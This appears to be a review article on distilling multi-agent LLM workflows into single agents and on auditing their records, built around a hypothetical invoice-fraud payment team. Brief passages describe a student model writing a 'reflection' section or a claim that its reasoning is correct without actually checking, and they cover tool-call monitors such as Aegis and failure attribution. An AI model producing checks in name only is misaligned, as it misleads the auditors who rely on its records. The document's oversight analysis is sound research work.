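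Two of the paper's other claims are stronger than its data supports. One is that process-aware distillation gives the best reasoning on every measure. A separate model graded 100 answers per dataset, and process-aware students scored highest on checking intermediate results and on coherence. But students that learned from diverse traces scored higher on splitting a problem into steps (3.38 against 3.23) and on finding errors (2.91 against 2.78). Their reasoning was also more predictable as measured by perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts a text.

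For the smallest student, a reward model 13 times larger left the average GSM8K score unchanged at 42.63% and slightly lowered the MedMCQA score. These results don't support the other claim, that the size of the reward model matters more than the size of the student.

AgentArk covers only reasoning in text and leaves tool use to future work. It also doesn't test whether an outsider could follow or check the student's work. In its worked example, a problem about coloured eggs, all five agents reach the answer, 27, by the same steps. The student writes out these steps, goes through them again in a closing paragraph, and ends by stating that its reasoning is correct. The result is easy to read, but the closing statement is weak evidence of a real check, because a model can write it without checking anything.

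### Roles and tools in one trace

A payment agent has to query databases and send money, so AgentArk's results are only indirect evidence about it. Chain-of-Agents, a 2025 method from Li and colleagues at the phone maker OPPO, is closer to what such an agent would need. Its training traces come from OAgents, an open-source team of agents that does web research. A program records the state of the task, the active agent and what that agent observes at each step, then writes the whole run as one text with labelled sections for activities such as planning, tool use and reflection. The student learns to write these sections itself. When it writes a tool call, the call runs outside the model and the result is added to the text.

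The filter is stricter than AgentArk's. It removes runs that have fewer than five interactions, give a wrong answer, contain redundant tool inputs or fail to follow instructions. It also removes some runs that contain no reflection, and all such runs for mathematics and programming. For search questions, it adds copies of runs in which a checking agent first gave the answer a low credibility score and the team then found the right one. The student therefore sees many examples of a check that led to a correction.

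The first stage of training is imitation, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t \notin O} \log \pi_\theta(\tau_t \mid \tau_{<t}, q)$$

where $q$ is the request, $\tau_t$ is token number $t$ of the trace, and $O$ is the set of positions that contain tool results. Leaving these positions out means that the student learns to write the query but not the reply. A payment model that learned to predict the bank's replies might start inventing them.

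Reinforcement learning follows. On web tasks, the reward is 1 if a judge model accepts the final answer and 0 otherwise. The questions are first filtered to make sure that tools matter. A model answers each one 32 times without tools, and the question is dropped if more than 30% of the answers are right.

The next table shows the percentage of correct answers the student, based on Qwen-2.5-32B, gave on three sets of hard questions: GAIA (tasks for a general assistant), BrowseComp (facts that are difficult to find online) and HLE (expert-level academic questions).

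| System | GAIA | BrowseComp | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| OAgents team, running on GPT-4.1 | 58.3 | 13.7 | 20.2 |
| Base model, no tools or training | 6.8 | 0.6 | 5.4 |
| Student after imitation | 50.5 | 10.0 | 16.3 |
| Student after reinforcement learning | 55.3 | 11.1 | 18.0 |

On GAIA, the student answers about three fewer of the 103 questions correctly than its teacher, which is impressive for a model much smaller than GPT-4.1. But WebSailor, a single-agent method that starts from the same base model, scored 53.2% on GAIA and 10.5% on BrowseComp, so training on a team's traces may have added only a little.

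In mathematics, much of the student's improvement came from reinforcement learning, which involves no teacher. Imitating traces raised its average on five competition benchmarks from 36.6% to 60.0%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 78.0%. ReTool, which trains one model of similar size to use a code interpreter, averaged 74.4%.

Li and colleagues report that the student uses 84.6% fewer tokens than a traditional multi-agent system. They compared efficiency on only ten GAIA tasks, so the exact figure is uncertain. A large saving is plausible, though, because the student doesn't pass messages between separate agents. They claim shorter response times only against methods other than OAgents, so the comparison doesn't show that the student is faster than OAgents, its teacher.

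A company could spend some of the saving on repeated attempts. With three attempts per GAIA question, the student answered 69.9% of the questions correctly at least once. When a judge model chose among the three answers, accuracy was only 57.3%, barely better than a single attempt. Retries are therefore much more useful when a reliable test can identify the right answer.

How well the student used unfamiliar tools also depended on its training. A version trained on programming and mathematics could use a web search tool it had never seen before, given only a description. A version trained on web search called an unfamiliar code tool at the right time but usually got the format wrong, and the task failed. A distilled agent might have similar trouble if the payment company's bank changed the format of its transfer instructions, so the company would need to test it again.

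### A recommender and a programmer

Two applied projects had very different results. *Internalizing Multi-Agent Reasoning for Accurate and Efficient LLM-based Recommendation* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distils a team of agents that predicts which item a user will choose next. In this team, a planner assigns work to agents that study the user's profile, long-term habits and recent interests. These agents can look up what similar users chose. A reflector checks their work, and a ranking agent orders the candidates.

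The student, STAR, learns from runs written as one text with a tag for each role. The training data includes only runs in which the teacher's top choice was the item the user chose. The text keeps the tool calls so that the student learns when to look something up.

STAR then goes through GRPO with a two-part reward. It gets 1 point if its output contains the required sections, including a plan and a reflection, and its tool calls have valid syntax. Otherwise it loses 1 point. It also gets up to 1 point depending on how high it ranks the right item. A correctly formatted output with a useless ranking therefore earns 1 point, while an output with a perfect ranking but no reflection earns 0. This strongly encourages the student to write a section labelled "reflection" but does not directly encourage it to reflect. An auditor who finds that section in every trace therefore learns very little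 about whether the model checked its work.

STAR scored higher than its teacher in all 15 test settings, with relative gains of 8.7% to 39.5%. The largest gain is misleading because it comes from a Yelp test in which the score rose from 8.1% to 11.3%, and both models did worse than chance. Each test has 20 candidates, and the score averages how often the right item is in the top one, top three and top five, so a random ranking would score 15%. On two other Yelp tests, matrix factorization, a much older and simpler technique, scored 42.0% and 65.9%, against STAR's 23.0% and 17.7%.

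The results on Amazon and Goodreads are better. On the standard Amazon test, for example, the teacher scored 68.4% and STAR 79.0%. A student can outperform its teacher because it trains on the teacher's successes and then on the correct outcomes, while the teacher works from instructions alone. The comparison shows the value of training on the task, and a team whose agents had the same training might have improved too.

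Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) had much less success in *SolAgent*. In their team of agents, one writes smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that nobody can change once they are in use, and another revises them. After each version, a tool called Forge compiles and tests the code, and another called Slither looks for security flaws. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 in both roles, the team's code passed 64.4% of the tests, compared with 25.6% for the same model working alone.

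The authors then trained Qwen3-8B on runs that had produced verified and secure contracts. Its pass rate rose from 0.33% to 1.31%, matching Qwen3-32B, a model four times its size. They describe this as evidence that distillation works, but the improvement is probably only four passed tests instead of one, because the published percentages fit a test set of about 17 files and 300 tests. The trained model is also far too weak to replace the team, which scored 64.4%, even though the team's score comes from the full benchmark and a much stronger model.

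The training data was probably part of the problem. To save memory, the researchers cut every example to 4,000 tokens, although more than two thirds of the examples in one of the two datasets were longer than 8,000. Student models did better when trained on the end of a run, which contains the finished code, than on the beginning.

A deeper problem is that the team's performance came largely from its tools. Without Forge's feedback, the team's pass rate fell from 64.4% to 26.2%, about the same as Claude working alone. The student writes its code in one pass, so it gets none of this feedback. Training can teach a model to write code that is more likely to compile, but checking whether a particular program compiles still requires running the compiler. A payment model can learn which changes of bank account tend to be suspicious, but it has to look up whether a supplier's account changed last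 week.

### What reaches the student

Each method drops some of the team's record before training starts. The table shows what remains in the material that the student learns from.

| Method | Failed runs | Disagreement | Role labels | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-only training | Discards them | Discards it | Discards them | Discards them |
| AgentArk | Discards runs with wrong answers | Keeps corrected mistakes and different routes to the same answer | The debaters have no roles | The debaters have no tools |
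| MACA | Can keep wrong answers that the agents agree on | Favours traces that match the consensus | The method doesn't depend on them | The method doesn't depend on them |
| Chain-of-Agents | Discards them | Keeps self-criticism and favours checks that led to a correction | Keeps them | Keeps the calls but doesn't train on the results |
| STAR | Discards runs with the wrong top choice | Keeps the reflector's section | Keeps them as tags | Keeps them |
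| SolAgent's student | Discards contracts that fail a check | Keeps some revisions, cut to 4,000 tokens | Makes each round a separate example | Keeps some, but the student works without tools |

Training data generally leaves out failed runs, though MAGDi's graphs include them. For the payment company, a failed run might be one where the checker cleared a forged invoice. Training only on successful runs would omit this example, so the company should save such runs separately and use them to test the student before it handles real money.

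## Which parts of a workflow should a single agent inherit?

A company can also distil a team of agents without training a model. It writes the team's roles into skills and gives them to one agent that runs on an unmodified model. The agent can still call real tools, which SolAgent's student couldn't, and people can still read its instructions. Deciding what to put in those instructions is hard, because some parts of a team's workflow help a single agent and others hinder it.

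### Turning roles into skills

Li calls this conversion "compilation." A language model reads each agent's role description and splits it into capabilities, each of which becomes a skill. If a capability matches one of the agent's tools, the model writes instructions for using that tool. Otherwise, it writes reasoning steps. It then adds the formatting instructions that replace the handoffs between agents.

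In the payment team, the matcher might become two skills, one that looks up a purchase order in the database and one that compares it with the invoice. Both would end with an instruction to produce output that the fraud-check skill can use. The procedure takes only the agents and the arrows between them as input, not the harness's rules for running them. The rule that the payer can't start before the checker has cleared the invoice would therefore disappear unless someone added it by hand.

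Li tested the conversion with GPT-4o mini on three small teams whose agents used no outside tools. Each pair of figures shows the team first and the single agent second.

| Benchmark | Accuracy (%) | Tokens per task | Seconds per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (maths) | 94 → 92 | 1,407 → 616 | 10.6 → 7.5 |
| HumanEval (code) | 100 → 100 | 1,400 → 749 | 7.2 → 3.0 |
| HotpotQA (questions) | 84 → 88 | 4,359 → 1,816 | 11.7 → 4.6 |

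On average, the single agent used 54% fewer tokens and took 50% less time, mainly because one call replaced three or four that each had to process the task again. The accuracy figures are less precise than they look. They are all even percentages, which would fit samples of only 50 questions, so the drop on GSM8K could come from a single question.

### Choosing from a large library

Each of these agents had only three or four skills. A company that converts many teams and pools the results could have hundreds, and the agent then has to find the right one. Li built an artificial library of up to 200 skills in areas such as mathematics, writing and translation. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini received a task and a list of skill descriptions and had to name the matching skill. Li fitted the results with the curve

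$$\mathrm{ACC} \approx \frac{\alpha}{1 + (n/\kappa)^{\gamma}}$$

where $n$ is the number of skills, $\alpha$ is the accuracy with a small library, $\kappa$ is the library size at which accuracy falls to half of $\alpha$, and $\gamma$ controls how steeply it falls. The estimate of $\kappa$ was about 92 for GPT-4o mini and 84 for GPT-4o.

The fitted curve falls more gradually than the phase transition Li describes, in which accuracy stays stable up to a critical size and then drops sharply. For GPT-4o mini, the curve gives an accuracy of about 90% with 20 skills, 72% with 50, 45% with 100 and 20% with 200. About half of the choices are already wrong at $\kappa$, so it is not a safe limit.

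Similarity between skills seems to affect selection accuracy more than the number of skills. With 20 clearly different skills, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini always chose correctly. When the 20 skills were ten pairs of similar ones, accuracy fell by 18 to 30 points. When each of ten skills had two similar competitors, GPT-4o scored 70% and GPT-4o mini 37%. Similarity probably also explains part of the drop in accuracy as the number of skills grows, because the full library has five skills in each of 40 categories, so larger samples contain more near-duplicates.

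It isn't clear how harmful these errors would be, because the paper describes the competitors in two ways. In the text, they do something different, such as computing an average when the task needs a sum. But the listed examples are near-synonyms, such as "Calculate Sum", "Compute Total" and "Sum Numbers", and any of these would give the right answer. Choosing at random among three synonyms would score 33%, close to GPT-4o mini's 37%. At the payment company, confusing two fraud-check skills would be harmless if they had the same instructions, but dangerous if only one required a call to the supplier.

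Li's remedy is hierarchical routing, in which the agent first chooses a category, such as "checking invoices", and then one of the few skills in it. With 60 to 120 skills, this raised accuracy from about 45% to 83–85% for GPT-4o mini and from about 63% to 72% for GPT-4o. The skills within each category were again near-synonyms, so some of this gain may have no practical value.

Later experiments with newer models suggest that agents more often fail by loading no skill. In *Skill-Use* (2026), accuracy fell mostly between one skill and ten, particularly for weaker models, and changed little between ten and 30. *Lost in Implicit Routing* (2026) also describes agents loading no skill as libraries grow, and reports that hiding the irrelevant descriptions largely fixed the problem. Li's threshold is also a poor guide for other models, because the number of skills at which selection worsens varies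 widely. In *SkillCoach* (2026), which used real skill documents, DeepSeek V4 Flash began to choose less well after about 26 irrelevant skills, and another model after about 194.

Very large skill libraries need a search step before the agent sees any of them. In *SkillsVote* (2026), GPT-5.5 searched a pool of 79,141 skills and scored 62.7 on one measure of its top ten suggestions, compared with 46.7 for the dedicated search system from *SkillRouter* (2026). The cost per search hardly rose as the pool grew.

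A payment agent with a handful of skills won't reach these limits, but it could still fail to load its fraud check. In the multi-agent team, the harness runs the checker on every invoice, whereas the single agent has to recognise that the check is relevant. If it doesn't, the only sign in the trace is the absence of the check.

### Tools, knowledge, pipeline rules and orchestration

Li's procedure tries to carry over everything in the agents' roles. Xu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *From Multi-Agent to Single-Agent*, tested a compiler based on it and found that copying a workflow faithfully can help or hurt. On textbook problems in causal estimation, copying raised an agent's accuracy in choosing a statistical method from 61.5% to 82.1%. On a set of database questions, the agent answered 60.0% correctly with no skill and 57.5% with the skill compiled from the workflow.

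They explain that a workflow contains four kinds of component, which a single agent shouldn't all inherit in the same way. The table sorts the payment team's components into these kinds and shows how AdaSkill, their conversion method, treats each one.

| Component | Payment example | AdaSkill's treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Tool: a program that the agent can call | The purchase-order database | Keeps it if it works for the new agent |
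| Knowledge: a statement of fact | "Forged invoices often name a new bank account" | Keeps it if it is relevant |
| Pipeline rule: an instruction about what to do and when | "If the account changed last week, phone the supplier" | Keeps or drops it, depending on a test |
| Orchestration: control over separate agents while they run | The harness blocks the payer until the checker has finished | Always removes it |

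Tools and knowledge give the agent more options, while pipeline rules restrict which options it tries. Any sentence that recommends, forbids or orders an action counts as a pipeline rule, even if it also states a fact or appears under the heading "knowledge".

### A test for pipeline rules

The test uses a statistic, $F$, that Xu and colleagues call Behavior-Outcome Freedom. They run an agent without any skill several times on the same problem and suggest a different approach each time. For every pair of runs, they measure how different the agent's behaviour was ($U$) and how different the scores were ($V$). Then

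$$F = 1 - \rho(U, V)$$

where $\rho$ is Spearman's rank correlation. It is 1 if the pairs come in the same order on both measures and −1 if they come in opposite orders, so $F$ lies between 0 and 2.

Suppose an agent handles the same disputed invoice three times, in runs A, B and C. One metric measures whether it used the approved method, and the runs score 0.8, 0.9 and 0.2. Another measures how close its figure came to the amount owed, and the runs score 0.9, 0.3 and 0.8.

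| Pair | Difference in behaviour | Difference in method score | Difference in amount score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| A and C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| B and C | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

From smallest to largest, the behaviour differences rank 1, 2, 3. The method differences also rank 1, 2, 3, so $\rho = 1$ and $F = 0$. The amount differences rank 3, 1, 2. Without ties, the correlation is

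$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d$ is the difference between a pair's two ranks and $n$ is the number of pairs. Here $d$ is −2, 1 and 1, the squares add up to 6, and $\rho = 1 - 36/24 = -0.5$. So $F = 1.5$ for the same three runs.

When $F$ is low, runs that behave differently also score differently, so rules that make the agent behave more like successful runs should raise its score. When $F$ is near 1, similar behaviour barely predicts similar scores. Above 1, similar runs tend to differ more in score than dissimilar ones, and restricting the agent to one approach may exclude others that work as well or better. AdaSkill keeps the pipeline rules if $F$ is below roughly 0.65 and drops them otherwise.

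However, $F$ can't show whether a particular set of rules is any good. Xu and colleagues prove that the rules change the expected score by

$$\text{Lift} = a\,S\,G$$

where $G$ is how much the expected score varies between behaviours, $S$ is how strongly the rules shift behaviour, and $a$, between −1 and 1, is how well the shift points towards high scores. (The proof assumes that the rules affect only which behaviour the agent chooses, and not how well it carries it out.) Two sets of rules can have the same $F$ and opposite values of $a$. For this reason, the method applies only to rules from published workflows that already perform well on the same task.

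### The same rules under two metrics

The clearest demonstration comes from causal estimation, such as working out how much a training programme raised wages. The source workflow, CAIS, has rules for choosing a statistical method, such as a ban on matching similar people when the data come from a randomised experiment. The two metrics are the share of cases in which the agent chooses the same method as the answer key and the average relative error of its estimates. On the textbook cases, $F$ was 0.10 for method choice and 1.01 for numerical error.

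Xu and colleagues then compared two skills that had the same tools and knowledge and differed only in whether they included the pipeline rules. On the same cases, the rules raised method-choice accuracy from 77.1% to 84.6%, but also raised numerical error from 23.1% to 26.3%. The accuracy gain equals 19.6% of the room for improvement above the skill-free agent's accuracy, and the increase in error equals 10.3% of that agent's error.

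The gain amounts to about three of the 39 textbook cases. On a second dataset, the rules added 25.0 points for method choice, which was one extra case out of 31. The low $F$ for method choice also comes partly from how behaviour is measured, because the measure is the method the agent chose and the score depends only on that method. Comparing the text of the traces instead, with the final answers removed, narrowed the gap between the two metrics but didn't close it (0.55 against 1.12).

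The broader evidence comes from 16 such matched comparisons, covering causal estimation, causal discovery (working out which variables affect which), feature engineering (preparing data for a predictive model) and database queries. The higher $F$ was, the less the rules helped, with a correlation of −0.80. The rules raised the score in the five comparisons with the lowest $F$ and lowered it in the other 11. But the comparisons come from only four kinds of task, and some share the same runs.

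The threshold works less well on a new kind of task. When set using three kinds of task and applied to the fourth, it picked the better of the two skills in 11 of the 16 comparisons, the same number as always dropping the rules would have. The resulting skills still did better on average than skills without any rules, mostly because of causal estimation. For that task, AdaSkill kept the rules for choosing a method and dropped those for computing the estimate. The combined skill chose the right method in 89.7% of textbook cases, more than either of the simpler skills. Sorting rules by the decision they affect may therefore be more useful than the exact threshold.

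### Speed and cost

AdaSkill was 2.4 to 17.7 times faster than the source workflows.

| Task | Minutes, source workflow | Minutes, AdaSkill | Cost, source workflow | Cost, AdaSkill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal estimation | 2.1 | 0.9 | \$0.172 | \$0.207 |
| Causal discovery | 32.5 | 3.1 | \$3.01 | \$2.50 |
| Feature engineering | 630 | 35.6 | \$13.63 | \$4.26 |
| Database queries | 6.0 | 1.7 | \$0.72 | \$0.45 |

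In causal estimation, however, the single agent cost about 20% more per case than the source workflow, CAIS. This is probably because CAIS is barely a multi-agent system. Ordinary code chooses the method and validates the result, and only some of the other steps call a language model. Replacing code with an agent that reasons about each step can easily cost more.

AdaSkill also scored higher than the source workflows on five of six overall measures, but much of that advantage may not come from distillation. The single agents all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, while the source workflows kept their original configurations. Even without a skill, the Sonnet agent had lower numerical error than CAIS on all three causal-estimation datasets.

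### The missing columns

AdaSkill answered almost as many questions correctly as the source team on Spider-120, a set of 120 questions about large company databases. But a second metric, SRR, fell from 88.3% to 7.5%, which looks like a serious loss.

The source team comes from *APEX-SQL* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) and turns questions into queries in the database language SQL. To select the columns that might be relevant, it marks columns to delete in one pass and columns to keep in another, then removes only those marked for deletion and not marked to keep. Separate agents then inspect the data in each remaining table, and a final step chooses the columns to give the query writer. The query writer works only from these columns, so a missing one can make the right query impossible.

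SRR scores a list of columns that the system submits along with its query. A question counts as a success only if the list includes every column in the reference query. The columns in the system's own query don't affect the score. The next table also shows what share of the needed columns the systems listed on average, and what share of the listed columns were needed.

| System on Spider-120 | Correct answers | SRR | Needed columns listed | Listed columns needed |
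|---|---|---|---|---|
| APEX-SQL team | 67.5% | 88.3% | 97.1% | 36.5% |
| Single agent, no skill | 60.0% | 0.8% | 8.4% | 21.7% |
| AdaSkill | 66.7% | 7.5% | 51.3% | 85.8% |

AdaSkill got 80 of the 120 questions right but submitted a complete list for only nine, so at least 71 of its correct queries came with an incomplete list. A few of these might have reached the right result through other columns, but the agent must usually have found columns that it didn't list. Most of the fall is therefore a change in reporting, and the distillation didn't cause it, since the same agent without a skill submitted complete lists even less often. The metric also favours the team, which listed many columns that the query didn't need. Measuring how many columns AdaSkill missed would require extracting the columns from its queries, which Xu and colleagues didn't do.

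Some intermediate work did disappear, though. The team's next stage depends on the list, which comes with evidence from the data, but no later step in the single agent uses it, so an incomplete list doesn't affect the answer. Someone who relied on AdaSkill's list to see which data an answer used would be misled in most cases and would do better to read the query. On BIRD-147, an easier set of questions, SRR fell much less, from 93.9% to 80.8%.

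### Steps that don't affect the score

$F$ predicts whether pipeline rules will improve a task score, but not whether anyone needs a step for oversight, such as the matcher's note about a price difference.

AdaSkill's default makes this worse. If every run on a problem gets the same score, $F$ is undefined for that problem. For tasks scored one question at a time, AdaSkill keeps the rules only if at least three test problems give a usable value. On Spider-120, SRR didn't vary on any of the ten test questions. If the payment company measured $F$ on genuine invoices that the agent always pays correctly, the scores wouldn't vary either. AdaSkill would then drop the rule about phoning the supplier, even though that rule exists for the rare fraudulent invoice.

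AdaSkill removes orchestration whatever the value of $F$. That is reasonable for a handoff that only moves text from one agent to another, but it would be a mistake for the block that keeps the payer from starting early. Before converting a workflow, the company should identify the rules and barriers that exist for control, keep them in the harness, and use $F$ only for the rest.

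## What can an auditor reconstruct from each design?

A rule that exists for control helps an outsider only if the system leaves evidence of whether it followed the rule. Auditability is the degree to which an outsider can use such evidence to establish what a system did, check it against policy and assign responsibility. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, write the verdict of a complete audit as

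$$V = (s, c, \nu, r, \sigma)$$

where $s$ is the action under audit, $c$ is the context in which it happened, $\nu$ is "comply" or "violate", $r$ is the component or chain of components responsible, and $\sigma$ is whatever protects the record from later changes.

### Five questions about a record

Each part of the verdict needs its own evidence, and a record can supply four parts and still lack the fifth.

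| Condition | Auditor's question | Payment record that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Lists a transfer but not the amount or the account |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Omits that the checker held the invoice twice before clearing it |
| Policy checkability | Did it comply? | Has no field for whether anyone phoned the supplier |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Names the payer but not the agent or person that started the payment |
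| Evidence integrity | Can I trust the record? | Sits in a database that any employee can edit |

Nian and colleagues measure both quantity and quality. A log that lists every transfer without details covers 100% of the actions, but nobody could reconstruct a single payment from it.

An auditor checking a policy may find that the system complied, that it violated the policy, or that the record is insufficient to tell. If a rule needs the fields $F_\pi$ and the relevant entries contain the fields $\hat{F}$, an auditor can decide the rule only if $F_\pi \subseteq \hat{F}$. One missing field can therefore make a rule uncheckable, no matter how much else the system logs. The framework covers only rules that a program can test, such as "no transfer within a week of an account change without a phone call", and not vaguer ones such as "don't pay suspicious invoices".

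The integrity scale has four levels. At the lowest, anyone can change an entry unnoticed. An append-only log prevents deletion and reordering. In a hash-chained log, each entry also includes a short code computed from the previous one, so a later edit breaks the chain. With digital signatures, an outsider can also verify the log without trusting the system that produced it. Both a team and a single agent can use any of the four levels.

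### One wrong payment

Suppose a forger poses as a supplier and persuades the payment company to change the bank account in its supplier database. Four days later, an invoice for \$40,000 arrives with the new account number. Company policy is to phone the supplier if the account changed within the past week, but nobody phones, and the money goes to the forger.

| Question | External team | One agent with a full tool log | Answer-only model |
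|---|---|---|---|
| What happened? | Answered | Answered | The decision and the bank's transfer record only |
| In what context? | Answered if the harness logs holds and retries | Answered if the harness logs holds and retries | Not answered |
| Did it break the phone rule? | Answered if phone calls go through a logged tool | Answered if phone calls go through a logged tool | Answered only by outside phone records |
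| Which part went wrong? | Often narrowed to a message between agents | Often narrowed to a step | Not answered |
| Is the record intact? | Depends on storage | Depends on storage | Depends on storage |

In the external team, the auditor might find that the matcher's database query returned the date of the account change, but the matcher told the checker only that the account and amount matched. The checker then cleared the invoice without the date that should have stopped it. A specific repair would be to let the checker look up the date itself.

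The single agent's log contains the same query, date and transfer, with no phone call in between, and it proves the violation just as well. But the date was in the agent's context all along, so the auditor can't tell from the tool calls whether the agent overlooked it or considered and dismissed it. Any reasons the agent wrote down might show which happened, if they are its real reasons. If the log records which skills the agent loaded, the auditor can also see whether it opened the fraud check.

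With the answer-only model, phone records may still prove that nobody called. But the auditor cannot tell whether the model followed a rule about how to reach the decision, such as "compare the invoice with the purchase order first". The auditor can still run the same model on the invoice with the old account number and see whether the decision changes. This test requires the exact model version and settings, and it shows only what tends to affect the model's decisions, not what happened on the day.

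### Evidence before, during and after the payment

Nian and colleagues argue that a company has to work on auditability at three stages. Before deployment, developers can *detect* gaps by inspecting code and settings. While the system runs, a program can *enforce* rules on each tool call and record the outcome. After an incident, investigators can *recover* what they can from the surviving evidence. They support each stage with results from their own tools, but they don't fully audit any single system.

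The detection evidence is the weakest. A scanner called Agent Audit reported 617 security problems in six well-known open-source agent projects and rated 269 of them critical. In 64% of cases, a tool accepted unchecked input from the model. Security flaws are only indirect evidence of how good the projects' records are. The count may also be too high. Only 134 of the findings were in the scanner's highest confidence tier, and in a scan of another project, OpenClaw, with a later version of Agent Audit, automatic triage dismissed 615 of 680 findings as likely false alarms.

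The enforcement evidence is more useful to the payment company. The program Aegis intercepts each tool call before it runs and allows it, blocks it or sends it to a person. It blocked all 48 attacks in a hand-picked set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. It added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, whereas a model call can take seconds. Aegis also writes a signed, hash-chained record of each call's arguments, result and policy decision. Because it works on tool calls, the company could use it to check calls to the bank whether four agents or one decided to pay. Its main gap is that it identifies the immediate caller but not everyone further up the chain.

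One recovery method that has been tested slightly biases each agent's choice of words according to a secret key. Someone with the keys can later estimate which agent wrote which passage, even from an unlabeled final document. In teams of four to six agents, the method attributed 82–87% of tokens correctly. In a separate test that removed all agent identifiers, agent-level attribution was only 21–24%. Guessing among four to six agents would score about the same, but competing methods scored 0–4%, so the measure may be stricter than it looks. The company would have to set up the keys in advance, and an auditor couldn't use them to find out whether anyone made a phone call that no log mentions.

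### Finding the step that went wrong

In the payment example, an auditor can find the lost date by reading a few messages. Other runs are much longer and contain several mistakes, only some of which matter. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces Who&When, a dataset of 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts labelled the agent and step responsible for each failure, which took them about 84 hours in total, or nearly half an hour per run. They were unsure about 15–30% of their labels.

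The label is the earliest mistake whose correction would have saved the run. Let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if run $\tau$ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let $\tau^{(i,t)}$ be the run that results from correcting what agent $i$ did at step $t$ and adjusting the later steps to follow from it. For a failed run, the responsible agent and step are

$$(i^*, t^*) = \arg\min_{(i,t):\, Z(\tau^{(i,t)})=0} t$$

By this definition, the matcher caused the wrong payment, because the checker would have stopped the invoice if the matcher had passed on the date. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead assigns the failure to a later agent if that agent had the job of catching the mistake and missed it. The checker would probably be at fault under that definition, because its job includes looking for recently changed accounts. A company should settle on a definition before an incident, because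 the same trace can support either conclusion.

In the 2025 study, the best automatic methods named the right agent in 53.5% of failures and the right step in 14.2%. Naming the agent is easier because one agent may act many times in a run, as *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out. In *AgenTracer* (2025), GPT-4.1 named the right agent in 43% of a hand-built team's failures but the right step in only 3%, even when given the correct solution.

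Newer methods are much more accurate. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) correctly identifies the agent responsible for a failure in 72.3% of cases on Who&When, and the step in 52.7%. It uses a language model to link each step to the earlier steps whose information it used. It then marks suspicious steps, traces where each error came from and whether a later step corrected it, and chooses the error that best explains the failure. In one run, an agent retrieved a table of films, a second agent overlooked *Demon Slayer* in it, and the final answer was five instead of six. The method correctly identified the second agent as the source of the error.

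Two other methods from the same month, October 2026, have lower step accuracy on this dataset. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 42%, and the results in *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) combine to about 47% across its two subsets. The ranking of the three methods isn't secure, though, because test conditions differ a lot between papers. Showing a model the whole log and asking for the faulty step was 15–18% accurate in DeFA's tests and about 42% accurate in BLADE's.

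Scores on planted errors are a poor guide to performance on real ones. Who&When Pro is a newer dataset in which researchers insert the errors themselves. After training on some of its runs, ReCast found the right step in 91% of separate test runs. Its accuracy on ordinary failures was 27–45%. Guo and colleagues also found that a field in the logs reveals the planted step in 636 of the 811 runs from one system. They removed the field, but a high score on this dataset means little if other researchers left it in.

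Even at 52.7% accuracy, an automatic method picks the wrong step almost half the time. DeFA's answer is within three steps of the right one in 72% of runs, so the company's auditor could use it to decide where to start reading. I wouldn't use it to assign blame without a person checking.

### More agents or a fuller record

A team of agents produces more messages than a single agent, which might make its failures easier to explain. TraceElephant, a benchmark by Chen and colleagues, allows a rough test of this. It contains 220 failed runs from two multi-agent systems and one single-agent system, SWE-Agent. For SWE-Agent, the benchmark treats functions such as planning and tool use as the components that could be at fault. The table shows how often one attribution method found the right component and step when given the full trace and the correct answer.

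| System | Right component | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Captain-Agent (assembles a team for each task) | 67.1% | 30.6% |
| Magentic-One (team with fixed roles) | 67.0% | 30.8% |
| SWE-Agent (single agent) | 63.6% | 29.6% |

The systems worked on different tasks, and only 44 of the failures came from SWE-Agent, so a moderate difference could have gone undetected. Still, these results give no real support to the idea that more agents make a failure easier to trace.

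The contents of the trace made a much bigger difference. When Chen and colleagues removed each agent's inputs and the description of the system, leaving mainly the outputs, accuracy fell from 66% to 54% for the component and from 30% to 17% for the step. They also judged that in at least 21% of the Who&When cases, a developer couldn't reliably find the cause from outputs alone. In the payment team, suppose the matcher did mention the date, but the harness cut it when shortening the message for the checker. If only outputs were logged, the checker would appear to have ignored the date. Logging its input as well would show that it never received the date.

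Being able to rerun the system from a chosen step raised average step accuracy slightly, from 30.3% to 33.3%, because the attribution method could test whether changing a suspicious step changed the outcome.

Handoffs contain useful evidence. BLADE examines how each decision used the information it received, and distinguishes an agent that misread a correct source from one that faithfully repeated an error. Adding these findings to a map of the dependencies between steps raised step accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points. In Magentic-One runs with planted errors, BLADE flagged misuse in 70% of the checked handoffs into the faulty step and 4% of those into earlier steps. On the natural failures in Who&When, however, only 11.9% of the decisions it flagged were the decisive error.

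This doesn't require separate agents either. A "handoff" in BLADE can be a tool result that an agent uses later, and a single agent's log contains many of these. The company could check whether its one payment agent used the date from the database correctly if the log includes both the database result and the decision that followed.

Whether to use several agents as auditors is a separate question from which design to audit. In *POIROT* (2026), a committee of agents correctly traced faults planted in a trading team in a little over half of the trials, compared with about two fifths for a single model. The committee probably also used more computation.

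### Records scattered among agents

A multi-agent workflow can be harder to audit than a single model if each agent keeps its own log. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) describes a case in which one agent's screen shows three tools and another's shows four. When the first agent's work triggers the second's, no screen shows the full sequence of eleven tool calls.

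The case is a scenario, and the paper doesn't measure how often such gaps occur. A language model prompted to look for threats in descriptions of multi-agent systems produced about 1,700 candidates, which a certified specialist then reviewed. The list is therefore more useful as a checklist than as evidence of how common the threats are.

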